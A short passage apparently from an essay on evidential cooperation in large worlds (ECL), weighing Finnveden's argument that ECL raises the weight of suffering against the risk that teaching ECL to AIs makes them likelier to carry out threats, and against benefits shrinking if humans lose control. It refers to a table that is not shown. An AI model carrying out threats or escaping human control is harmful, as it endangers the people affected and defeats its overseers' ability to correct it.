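ECL may itself be a reason to give suffering more weight. *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* considers people whose idea of a good future depends on many specifically human details, but who object to suffering wherever it occurs. Among distant agents, the objection may be far more common than the ideal. If ten times as many agents shared the objection as shared the ideal, and each was half as correlated with the person deciding, Finnveden calculates that preventing suffering would become five times as valuable.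 In the table, someone who started with a *w* of 1 would move to 5 and turn against the training if E was 0.9. Accepting the case for ECL could therefore lead someone to oppose teaching it to AIs in a form that made them more likely to carry out threats.

The benefits also shrink if humans lose control, because much of the trade would then serve beings whose values people do not share. If only a tenth of the 5 units went to things people cared about, the training would be worth 0.5 units to them. With E at 0.9, even someone who gave suffering no extra weight would then reject the training.
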